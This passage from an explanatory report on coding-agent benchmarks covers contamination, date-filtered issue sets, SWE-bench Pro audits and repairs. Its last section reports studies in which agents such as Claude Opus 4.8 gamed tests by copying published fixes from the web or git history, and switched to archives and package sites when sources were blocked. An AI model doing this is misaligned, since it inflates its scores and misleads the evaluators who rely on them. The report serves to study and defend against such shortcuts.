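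Strange names might also make code harder for anyone to follow. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model's score stayed at 17.27%. That is reassuring, but the score represents only 19 solved tasks. If the disguise alone had lowered the score by the same proportion as on Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer tasks, and chance could easily mask a difference that small.

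In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) removed tasks the model had probably seen and left the others unchanged. They removed a task if its fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. This left 174 of the 500 Verified tasks for most of the top ten leaderboard entries and 149 for the two that used GPT-5. Scores fell by between 5.2% and 11.8% of their original values. The leader's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%.

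However, the 174 remaining tasks are harder on average. Tasks that would take a developer one to four hours make up 14% of them, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. Weighting the results on the remaining tasks to match the original mix of difficulty shrinks the leader's loss from 4.1 points to 1.2, and the tenth entry's from 8.3 to 5.3. The remaining tasks may be contaminated too, since a model could have learned a fix from an older copy of the code.

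Wu and colleagues also found that the relative loss fell from 42.5% for a model from 2023 to 5.2% for one from 2025. Stronger models probably remember more code but depend on it less, because they can solve most of the tasks without it. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs that already exist on GitHub, measures the share of 12-token sequences in an agent's code that also occur in the original. This share exceeded 50% in 30 cases for Claude Fable 5 and in 25 for Claude Opus 5, but never went above 34% for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

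That is less reassuring near the top of SWE-bench Verified, where many of the remaining points come from flawed tasks like django-14725, which models can pass in few ways other than from memory. Models from different companies also differ in how much they recite. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never exceeded 15% on the *E2E-SWE* measure. If the same difference holds for SWE-bench Verified, a Claude model could lead GPT-5.6 Sol by a few points on that benchmark without being better at fixing new bugs.

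## SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live: testing on issues newer than the model

A model can't have memorised the fix for a bug that nobody had reported when its training ended. To limit contamination, SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, and SWE-bench-Live, from Microsoft, keep collecting issues from public GitHub projects, so that some are newer than most models. Both use SWE-bench's format but automate most of the work that people did for the original, using programs and language models.

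### Collecting tasks automatically

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) started from about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues in more than 30,000 mostly Python projects. It kept the merged ones that resolved a single issue, changed no more than 15 files and added or changed tests, which left about 153,400 candidates. The single-issue rule would probably have excluded sympy-18199, the unfair task from SWE-bench Verified whose pull request closed three issues.

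Each candidate then needs a working environment, with the libraries the project used at the time. For SWE-rebench, a language model read the project's setup files, wrote installation instructions and revised them if the installation failed. This worked for at least one task in only 31% of the projects, so the dataset over-represents projects that are easy to install.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the same job to an agent called RepoLaunch, which runs commands in a container until the project's own tests pass. Old code often breaks with new libraries. Suppose the expenses library relied on a currency package that later renamed a function. With the latest version installed, the library's tests would fail even if the agent being tested fixed the missing cent. RepoLaunch's "time-machine" limits the installer to versions released before the date of the old code.

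A program then runs the tests before and after the human fix. As in SWE-bench, at least one test must go from failing to passing. Zhang and colleagues repeat this several times and discard tasks with inconsistent results. SWE-rebench had 21,336 tasks left after this step, most of them meant for training models, and its first benchmark used 294.

Checking whether the tasks are fair is harder to automate. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on the labels OpenAI's reviewers had given SWE-bench tasks in 2024. It agreed with the reviewers 67% of the time on whether the tests were fair and 79% of the time on whether the issue was clear. A program that always gave the most common clarity label would have agreed with them 80% of the time, because 329 of the 413 trial examples had that label.

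The team therefore takes more care with the leaderboard. In the conference talk *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov (2026) describes several rounds of screening by language models, followed by trial runs with agents. The team collects 10% more tasks than it needs, because some faults show up only when an agent attempts the task. People then check that the remaining tasks are solvable and hard enough.

Finally, the team's leaderboard, SWE-rebench (2026), lets readers choose a range of issue dates and marks a model's score in red if any of the issues are older than the model's release.

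### Sizes and latest results

SWE-bench-Live started in May 2025 with 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, all based on issues from January 2024 or later. A month later it had 1,565 tasks from 164 projects, with monthly updates planned, according to the project's website (SWE-bench-Live, 2025). The best result in the original paper was 19.25%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the open-source harness OpenHands.

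SWE-rebench's batches are much smaller. It had 48 tasks for December 2025 and 57 for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 led the February batch with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4%. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that the next batch had 110 tasks and covered March, April and part of May. By then the team had decided to publish larger batches less often. Nebius' downloadable collection, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, contains 860 Python tasks.

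In July 2026 SWE-rebench added Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript. Badertdinov (2026) released 111 hard tasks from that update as *SWE-rebench-07-2026*. GLM-5.2 had the highest score among open-weight models, 62.9%, according to Daily News' *SWE-rebench Benchmark Releases Multilingual Update for Software Engineering Tasks*. It solved 81.1% of the tasks at least once in five attempts.

### Why scores fall on new issues

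Models do much worse on these tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. In each row of the table, the same team ran the model on both sets.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Newer issues | Source of newer issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.2% | 19.3% | SWE-bench-Live, January 2024 to April 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% | SWE-rebench, March and April 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% | SWE-rebench, March and April 2025 |
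| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | SWE-rebench, March and April 2025 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | SWE-rebench, March and April 2025 |

Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents are overfitted to SWE-bench, but the tasks in their SWE-bench-Live are also harder. The median fix changes 24 lines in two files. Claude 3.7 solved 48% of the tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but less than 10% when the fix touched three or more files. In SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, 39% of the tasks would take a developer less than 15 minutes.

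The new tasks are probably less fair too, since nobody removed the unclear issues and overly strict tests from SWE-bench-Live. GPT-4o's score doubled when OpenAI cleaned SWE-bench in 2024, with no increase in memorization. Going from a cleaned set to an uncleaned one could likewise halve a score, and Claude 3.7's score fell by slightly more than half.

The results by date also suggest that memory was not the main cause. Prathifkumar and colleagues put Claude 3.7's training cut-off at November 2024, so its training data could have included the fixes to many of SWE-bench-Live's issues. If that had helped much, its score should have dropped on issues created after that date. The score stayed roughly level from early 2024 to early 2025, with a slight dip at the end of 2024. Claude 3.7 may still have memorised the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are older and more widely copied.

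SWE-rebench allows a similar check, because Badertdinov and colleagues also ran their models on issues from January 2025. Four models released in 2024, which can't have seen either batch, scored nearly two points higher on average on the March and April issues than on the January ones, so the later batch was probably a little easier. The newer models, some of which may have seen the January issues, showed no such gain. Remembering those issues may have raised their January scores by about two points, but with so few models this could easily be chance.

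The order of two models can be more informative than their scores, since harder tasks should lower both scores. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 led the December version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 2.6 on the January issues, but trailed it by 0.6 on the March and April issues. These results are consistent with the newer version having memorised some of the older tasks, although the last two gaps are small enough to be noise.

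Similarly, two models with nearly equal scores on SWE-bench Verified scored differently on newer issues in 2026. Steel.dev (2026), a directory of benchmark results, lists company-reported Verified scores of 78.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 77.8% for GLM-5. On SWE-rebench's February issues, Gemini 3 Flash scored 52.5% and GLM-5 scored 62.8%. However, the companies used their own harnesses for the Verified scores, and a ten-point gap on 57 tasks is only suggestive.

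### How many tasks a cut-off leaves

Filtering by date leaves fewer tasks, which makes the score less precise. Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench-Live, has 50 issues from each month from October 2024 to March 2025. Claude 3.7 in OpenHands resolved 53 of these 300 issues, or 17.67%. If the model's training data ended in November 2024, only the 200 issues from December to March would remain after filtering.

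A more cautious evaluator might accept only issues newer than the model version, which is dated February 19, 2025. That leaves March as the only full month, with 50 tasks. The standard errors in the table use the formula from the first section, with the score held at 17.67%.

| Issues counted | Tasks | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 2.2 points | 13.4% to 22.0% |
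| After the training cut-off | 200 | 2.7 points | 12.4% to 23.0% |
| March 2025 only | 50 | 5.4 points | 7.1% to 28.2% |

Claude 4, for which Prathifkumar and colleagues give a cut-off of March 2025, would have no eligible tasks at all.

SWE-rebench runs each model five times, and the error margins on its leaderboard measure only how much the average score varies by chance from run to run. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February, that margin was 0.66 points, while the error from having only 57 tasks was about 6 points. The model's 95% interval therefore runs from about 53% to 78%, which includes the scores of all the top 25 entries. Comparing the models task by task would separate some of them.

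Using 500 tasks would reduce the standard error to about 2 points. At February's rate, collecting that many would take nine months, and by then many of the tasks would be older than the newest models. The larger batches since the spring are a compromise. With 110 tasks, the standard error at a score of 65% is about 4.5 points.

### Comparing one month with another

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.9% on the January 2026 issues, according to Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, and 65.3% on the February issues. The February tasks were new, and the team had also changed the harness. It removed the limit of 80 steps per task and the worked demonstrations in the prompt. For some tasks, it also began telling the agent the names of the functions that the hidden tests call.

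Subtracting the same number of points from every February score would not correct for this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 12.9 points between the two months and GLM-5 gained 20.7, so GLM-5 went from five points behind to almost three ahead.

The team therefore runs about thirty models on each new batch in the same harness, so that readers can at least compare models within a batch. This is fairly cheap. Five runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on the February batch cost about $320, if the listed $1.12 per problem is the price of one attempt. But the team retires older models as it adds new ones, and 63 of the 97 entries on the February leaderboard have no score for that month. As a result, developers can't use the leaderboard to tell how much models have improved in a year.

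The choice of tasks also keeps scores down. Badertdinov says tasks every model solves add little to a comparison, and the team checks that its tasks are challenging enough. If the team keeps replacing easy tasks with harder ones, scores could stay near 60% for years while models improve. The benchmark would then saturate more slowly, but its scores would be a poor measure of progress over time.

### Uncertain cut-offs and used tasks

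Companies don't always publish a model's training cut-off, and a stated month may not cover data added late in training. SWE-rebench therefore uses the model's release date, which is public and should be later than any of the training data. This can be stricter than necessary. The version of GPT-5.4 on the leaderboard is dated March 5, 2026, so all the February issues count as potentially contaminated, even if its training data ended months earlier. Newly released models often have no clean score until the next batch of issues. A date filter also can't stop an agent from finding the published fix on the web during the test.

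Each batch also becomes public on release, so later models can train on it. SWE-rebench's larger dataset is meant for training, and Badertdinov says that leading laboratories have used it. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extended the collection method to other programming languages, again mainly to supply training tasks. Training on thousands of tasks from the same source may raise a model's score on the next batch even if it has never seen those issues, and checking dates won't reveal this.

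Newer issues can have overly strict tests too, because developers still write tests to suit their own fixes. Badertdinov describes one test that requires exact wording in an error message. Another common fault is that tests require function names the issue doesn't mention. SWE-rebench has given agents these names since February, which helps. With the name, an agent working on the pylint task from SWE-bench Verified would have known to call its function `get_annotation`.

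SWE-bench-Live has less protection against such faults, because Zhang and colleagues designed it to need "minimal—ideally zero—manual effort". Repeating the test runs filters out tests that pass or fail at random, but not overly strict ones, because the human fix passes those every time.

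## SWE-bench Pro: audit, repair and a score of 99.4%

Using newer issues limits what a model can have memorised, but the tests for those issues can still be unfair. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, tried to solve both problems with SWE-bench Pro, released in September 2025. Scale also meant it to be hard enough to stay useful as agents improved. OpenAI recommended the benchmark until it audited the tasks itself in July 2026. Scale has since repaired the public tasks, and the best agent now solves all but four of the tasks that remain in the set.

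### Longer changes and private code

SWE-bench Verified saturated quickly partly because many of its tasks are small. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, note that 161 of its 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. They excluded such small changes from their own benchmark, whose reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 actively maintained projects, mostly in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. A cap of about 100 tasks per project prevents any single project from dominating the benchmark, as Django does in Verified.

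| Split | Tasks | Projects | What Scale publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Tasks and results |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private, from startups | Results only |

The open-source projects have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons. This is weak protection, because anyone can download the code. When OpenAI questioned models in February, it found some signs of memorisation here too. The commercial code is much safer because it was never public.

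To make the tests fair, people rewrote each task description and added a list of requirements. Where necessary, they also added an "interface", which names the functions and classes that the hidden tests use. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, though the additions probably also contain useful hints.

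They also make the tasks less like ordinary requests. One task asks the agent to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a competing benchmark, presents the task as an example of over-specification and reports that its instruction is 6,008 characters long and mentions about 39 names from the code. Anyone who could write that instruction would already have done much of the design work.

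### From 23.3% to 80.3%

When SWE-bench Pro launched, GPT-5 had the best score, 23.3%. Eight months later, by OpenAI's count, the best score had risen to 80.3%. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* lists 80.3% as Claude Fable 5's score.

About a third of the rise in scores required no new model. Scale's first runs limited agents to 50 turns and $2 per task. GPT-5, set to reason harder, scored 25.9% under those limits. At the same setting, it scores 41.8% on Scale Labs' leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*, which allows up to 250 turns and has no cost limit.

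Newer models account for most of the rest. AI Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a directory of published results, lists 56.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 and 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview in April. The developers reported these scores themselves, and scores on this benchmark depend heavily on who runs it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, ran several models in a plain command-line harness called Terminus-2. The table compares two of the results in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* with those from the developers and from Scale.

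| Who ran the models | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Their developers | 57.7% | 53.4% |
| Scale Labs, in mini-swe-agent | 59.1% | 51.9% |
| CAIS, in Terminus-2 | 50.5% | 56.7% |

GPT-5.4 leads by four to seven points in the first two rows and trails by six in the third. The harness may not fully explain the reversal, because CAIS also blocked some of the ways an agent could look up the published fix.

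### What OpenAI's audit found

OpenAI began its July audit with an automated filter, which examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. It then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, agents explored each project, ran its tests and studied how models had failed, repeating this several times per task before a researcher made the final decision. Through this review, OpenAI judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

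In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion from the description, tests and gold patch before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two reviews' figures and applies to the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% from its audit of SWE-bench Verified. The comparable figure for Verified was 16.4%, so SWE-bench Pro seems to have been worse, although in both audits people reviewed only the tasks that had already looked suspicious.

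OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds: overly strict tests, low-coverage tests, underspecified instructions and misleading instructions. Underspecified instructions leave out requirements that the tests check and an agent could not reasonably infer, while misleading ones point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. In an Open Library task described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instruction specified one space, but the hidden test required two.

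Low-coverage tests raise scores and the other faults lower them, so subtracting 30% from 100% doesn't give the highest fair score. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, more engineers chose low coverage as the main fault than any other, and an honest agent can pass those tasks. If the other 180 broken tasks were impossible to pass fairly, the highest fair score would be about 75%. The agent-led review found fewer broken tasks but also fewer with low coverage, which gives nearly the same result, 77%.

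Claude Fable 5 had already scored above both ceilings. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the unrepaired benchmark, according to the *SWE-bench Pro* page of the tracker LLM Reference. That score equals about 680 solved tasks, at least 119 more than either ceiling allows. As with SWE-bench Verified, the model may have remembered fixes or guessed unstated details, or the reviewers may have been too strict. On SWE-bench Pro, some agents had also copied fixes from the projects' version histories, as the next section describes.

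OpenAI named no replacement when it withdrew its recommendation. It called instead for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

### Repairing the tasks

Two groups tried to repair the existing tasks. The first released SWE-Bench Pro Verified in September 2026, which revised 102 tasks that public bug reports and outside audits, including OpenAI's, had flagged. The group checked its changes by running models on the new versions, but a model that remembers the gold patch may pass even if the instruction is still inadequate.

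Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), from Scale and the AI company Reflection AI, went further in October with *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which examined all 731 public tasks. After two rounds of repairs, a language model compared each task's instruction with its tests and gold patch, and a human auditor reviewed the problems it reported. Four combinations of model and harness also attempted every task, and a judge model decided whether the agent or the task had caused each failure. These attempts exposed 39 suspect tasks that the comparison had missed.

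These checks flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three contracted engineers, each working in a programming language they use professionally, spent 404 hours reviewing the flags, about two hours per task. At an assumed $100 an hour, the review would cost about $40,000, the same as 22 full runs of Claude Code on the finished benchmark.

The engineers' rule was that if the gold patch adds a behaviour that the hidden tests check, the instruction must state that behaviour but not how the gold patch produces it. They did not change tests to suit instructions, and if the tests were at fault, they normally dropped the task. In one dropped task, from the project Flipt, the agent had to add a cache, but the tests covered only its error handling, so a cache that stored nothing would have passed.

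One repaired task asked the agent to make the security scanner Vuls list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test includes an application at `/System/Applications/Sample.app` whose name the scanner can't read from the application's own files. The gold patch uses the folder name without `.app` instead, so the test requires `Sample`. But the original instruction said to preserve names exactly as returned, apart from trimming spaces. Some agents therefore reported `Sample.app` and others kept the error text, and both groups failed.

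Under the new instruction, the agent must use the name of the enclosing folder "with its .app extension removed" and leave unreadable fields empty. The test is unchanged. All five systems that Dan and colleagues compared on this task then solved it.

The team gave each new instruction to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, and accepted it only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This is better evidence of fairness than asking a reviewer whether the text looks complete, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified in 2024. The tasks may also be shorter than the hours to days that Deng and colleagues said a professional might need. The release contains 167 edited instructions, so if the 404 hours include the second engineers' work, those engineers averaged less than two and a half hours on each.

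### Why 66% and 30% are different measures

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. Those 480 tasks are 66% of the original benchmark, more than twice the share OpenAI estimated was broken. The table lists each task once, under its main fault.

| Main fault | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction omits | 119 | 22 | Lowers them |
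| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Lowers them |
| Instruction gives away part of the answer | 18 | 4 | Raises them |
| Tests are inadequate | 1 | 33 | Mostly raises them |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | Mostly lowers them |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Little or none |

OpenAI counted tasks whose result it didn't trust, while Dan and colleagues counted every task they removed or whose own files they changed. For 223 tasks, they changed only the files that run the tests and read the results. Many of these scripts used to run a project's entire test suite, which could exhaust the computer's memory, and now run only the relevant part. A task changed only in this way may have been fair and usually graded correctly. The 21 tasks in the last row had no confirmed fault.

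Without those two groups, 236 tasks remain, or 32% of the original 731. That is within OpenAI's range of 27.4% to 34.1%, although the two teams may not have picked the same tasks. Both teams also report a group of 200 tasks, but OpenAI judged its 200 broken, while Dan and colleagues only suspected that theirs were and left 43 of them unchanged after review.

### A score of 99.4%

The 642 remaining tasks form SWE-Bench Pro V2. During a test, the agent has no network access except to its own model, and the harness grades its patch in a clean container. Dan and colleagues selected a Hard split of 51 tasks that models from at least two of five families had failed. The table shows six of the eleven systems they tested.

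| Model | All 642 tasks | Tasks failed | Hard split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 4 | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 6 | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 16 | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 20 | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 33 | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 82 | 52.9% |

At least one system solved each of the 642 tasks, so none is impossible. Removing impossible tasks also brought the top score closer to 100%, which leaves very little room for a better model to score higher. A future model that solved all 642 would beat Opus 5 on four tasks and lose on none. If the two models were equally good, four differing results would still all favour the same model one time in eight, so no model can show a statistically significant improvement over Opus 5 in a single run of V2.

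*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which introduces 100 new tasks written by working engineers, argues that a benchmark with very close top scores can't distinguish configurations, however well-made its tasks are. Dan and colleagues agree that small differences among the strongest systems mean nothing, but they think V2 is still useful. Most systems in use are smaller or cheaper than the leaders, and V2 clearly separates many of them. Haiku 5.5 fails 82 tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash fails 33, a difference far too large to be chance.

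Dan and colleagues also ran three open-weight models in three harnesses each. Inkling's score ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%, so V2 can distinguish configurations of a weaker model. Kimi K3's scores differed by less than two points, but it used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 1.3 million in another. A developer choosing a harness would want to know that, and the comparison makes sense only if the tasks are solvable and correctly graded. They also suggest using V2 as a regression test for agent products. If a new version fails a task that all recent systems solve, its developers should find out why.

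These are good reasons to keep V2, but it doesn't help measure progress among the strongest systems. The Hard split is little better for this purpose. Opus 5 failed only one of its 51 tasks, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not separate the top four systems. Its wide range of scores also partly reflects how they chose the tasks, since a set built from models' failures will produce low scores for some of those models. They edited 39 of the 51 instructions after selecting the tasks, so models may have failed some of them because the instructions were unclear rather than because the tasks were hard.

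### Whether the models remember the fixes

Dan and colleagues state that the public projects and their fixes are older than the models they tested. Opus 5 is also one of the models that reproduced large parts of existing GitHub programs in *E2E-SWE*, so it is reasonable to suspect that it remembered some of the fixes.

The repairs provide some evidence against memorization. A model that remembered the Vuls patch would have removed `.app` and passed the original task, but no system did. Dan and colleagues report that every earlier configuration had failed 18 of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, and that all the frontier systems now solve 15 of them. The clearer instructions made the difference on those tasks. But memory had evidently not helped models on these tasks before the repairs. We therefore learn little about whether it helped on the hundreds of tasks that they had always passed.

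Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38.8% of the problems in a test built from companies' private code, compared with 99.1% on V2. The private-code test has only ten tasks, however, and they may be harder than V2's.

Scale built its commercial split the same way as the public one, which allows a closer comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the commercial ones. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, reports on its page *SWE-bench Pro* that the newer model Muse Spark 1.1 scored 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the commercial ones. This ten-point gap is too large to be chance, but Deng and colleagues attributed the earlier gap to the greater complexity of commercial code, which could also explain this one.

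The held-out split comes from open-source projects similar to the public ones, so it would make a fairer comparison. A much lower score on it would suggest that models had adapted to the published tasks. Equal scores would not rule out memorization, because the code and fixes behind the held-out tasks are also public. Scale does not publish results for the held-out split. V2 repairs only the public split, so its scores are no longer directly comparable with scores on the other two splits, which may still contain the old faults.

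## Agents that look up the answer during the test

An agent can still read the published solution to a repaired task. For the expenses library, that solution is in the maintainer's pull request, every later release and any recent copy of the project.

The fix may also be inside the sandbox. Most projects use Git, which stores each change as a commit. To prepare a task, an evaluator usually copies the whole project and sets its files back to the day of the issue, but the later commits stay in Git's storage unless the evaluator deletes them.

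### The first reports

According to Dan and colleagues, users reported in 2025 that SWE-bench's containers still held later commits, including fixes, and SWE-bench Pro turned out to have the same fault. The SWE-bench team had written code to hide these commits, but the code missed some, so the team patched it.

That November the team also checked how often submitted patches contained the gold patch word for word. Among entries on SWE-bench Verified, the average was 6.7% of tasks and the maximum was 13%, excluding one entry that had probably included gold patches by mistake (SWE-bench, 2025). These rates are too low for agents to have copied most fixes verbatim, but they are weak evidence about whether agents looked up answers. Nearly a third of the benchmark's fixes change only one or two lines, so an agent that never looked up the answer will sometimes match the gold patch, and an agent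 that copies a longer fix may reword it.

Transcripts are better evidence. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had given agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install software packages. In late 2025 it had language models search its old transcripts for cheating, and people confirmed the successful cases the models found. OpenAI's o3 had read a newer version of the code and used it to solve 2 of 498 tasks. Claude Opus 4 had looked at some later commits, but never at the fix for the task it was working on. The reviewers found no successful lookups by the other three models.

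That makes two successes in about 2,490 transcripts. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced the review for CAISI, put the rate at 0.1% and call it a lower bound because the reviewers may have missed some cases. Attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successes.

### Cursor's study of Claude Opus 4.8

Newer models found the answers far more often. In 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and its own coding models, examined 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at the model's highest effort setting. An auditing agent read each transcript without knowing whether the run had passed and judged whether the model had retrieved the known fix, as Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*.

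In 57% of the transcripts, Opus 4.8 found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In another 9%, it took the fix from the project's history, which was possible because Cursor's containers were older than SWE-bench's patch to prevent this. Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that passed.

Sometimes the sandbox contained evidence that a fix existed. One task came from a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container, but that copy was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug and went looking for the solution.

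Cursor then reran the models with both sources closed. It replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked network access except to approved sites that distribute software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The table compares these losses with the results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

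| Model | Multilingual, open | Multilingual, closed | Points lost | Points lost on SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 | under 1 |

Looking up answers exaggerated Anthropic's progress. Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 on the Multilingual tasks by 14.8 points in the open test, but by only 6.0 in the closed test. Lookup also changed the ranking. Composer 2.5 leads Opus 4.6 by almost three points in the open test, but trails it by more than four in the closed test.

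Losses varied among newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points on the Multilingual tasks. Opus 4.8 lost about 4 or 5 points at its three lower effort settings and 8 or 9 at the two highest. Cursor also saw more attempts when it told the model to keep working without stopping. The 63% therefore describes one model in one setup. Cursor prefers tests built from private code, including its own, so it has an interest in showing that public ones leak. However, it also reported that its own model had the largest loss on SWE-bench Pro.

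### How many tasks needed the lookup

Opus 4.8 solved about 637 of the 731 tasks in the open test, but it had retrieved the fix for about 401 of them. Excluding those leaves about 236, or 32% of all tasks. In the closed test, however, it solved about 534, only 103 fewer than in the open test. If all 103 were among the 401, Opus 4.8 could solve the other 298, or 74% of the tasks it had copied, without looking up the fix.

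This assumes that the auditor classified the runs correctly, that Opus 4.8 solved all 236 of the other tasks again, and that it solved none that it had failed in the open test. Two runs of the same model rarely match this closely. If it failed 15 of the 236 in the closed sandbox, perhaps because it could no longer read some documentation, the share rises to 78%. If it instead solved 15 tasks it had failed before, the share falls to 71%. In both cases, most of the copied tasks were probably within its ability.

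Some of the 103 lost tasks may have been unfair, since a published fix supplies the details that a flawed task leaves out. Opus 4.8 may also have solved some of the 298 by remembering the fix rather than by reasoning.

Dan and colleagues made a more direct check while repairing SWE-bench Pro. On 351 of the tasks it solved, a frontier model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks (68%). This comparison doesn't depend on assumptions about the other tasks, although the model might still have found some fixes elsewhere on the web.

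SWE-Bench Pro Verified, the earlier repair, blocked a list of code-hosting sites and hid leftover test files. Dan and colleagues report that 186 of one model's passes then became failures, while 15 failures became passes. Chance alone should have produced about as many changes in each direction, so most of the 186 passes must have depended on the leaks. The net loss of 171 tasks would be 23 percentage points if the model attempted all 731.

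Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, found the same pattern in three open-weight models on SWE-bench Multilingual. They removed later commits from every container, then ran each task with and without web access. Three judge models read the transcripts and decided by majority whether the agent had used a shortcut, either web lookup or code recalled from training. The last column shows results when the instructions forbade shortcuts.

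| Model | Score, web open | Runs solved with a shortcut, web open | Score, web closed | Score, web open but shortcuts forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 35.7% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 63.9% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 72.1% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

Qwen3.8 used a shortcut and passed in 72% of its runs, yet blocking web access lowered its score by less than 13 points. Recalled code partly made up for the lost access. Without the web, the judges still counted 26% of its runs as solved with a shortcut, and nearly all of those relied on code the model remembered.

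An evaluator who reads the transcripts and fails every run that contains a lookup will therefore underestimate the model. Opus 4.8 would score 32% this way, less than half its score in the closed test. Closing the sandbox and running the tasks again is better.

### Closing the sandbox

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, found that when one source of answers is blocked, agents turn to another. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a training run in which the SWE-bench Pro score of the company's Laguna M.1 model jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, because the agent had been finding fixes in the projects' histories. That score would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models.

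After Poolside removed the later commits, agents looked for the fixes on GitHub. Blocking GitHub helped, but it was awkward because the software that prepared the containers and graded the results also needed access. Agents then tried web archives, package sites and other code hosts. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives M.1 a score of 49.2% in repaired containers, and a review of the transcripts found no significant lookup. The model had probably changed since that weekend, so lookup may not explain the whole difference in scores.

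Evaluators disagree about how much commit history to remove. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of larger coding tasks, deletes the commits made after the task's starting point but keeps the earlier ones, which a developer could have read. *SWE-sweep* (2026), in which agents search a codebase for bugs, provides no history. Removing all of it is simpler and safer, but the agent can't find out when or why someone wrote the code.

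Network restrictions also vary. Blocking a list of sites will always miss some, and even a list of permitted sites may include one that contains the answer. Cursor's closed test permitted package sites, where later releases of some projects contain the fix. In CAISI's transcripts, o3 sometimes installed the latest release of a library and read the corrected code there. The scores from Cursor's closed test may therefore still reflect a few such lookups.

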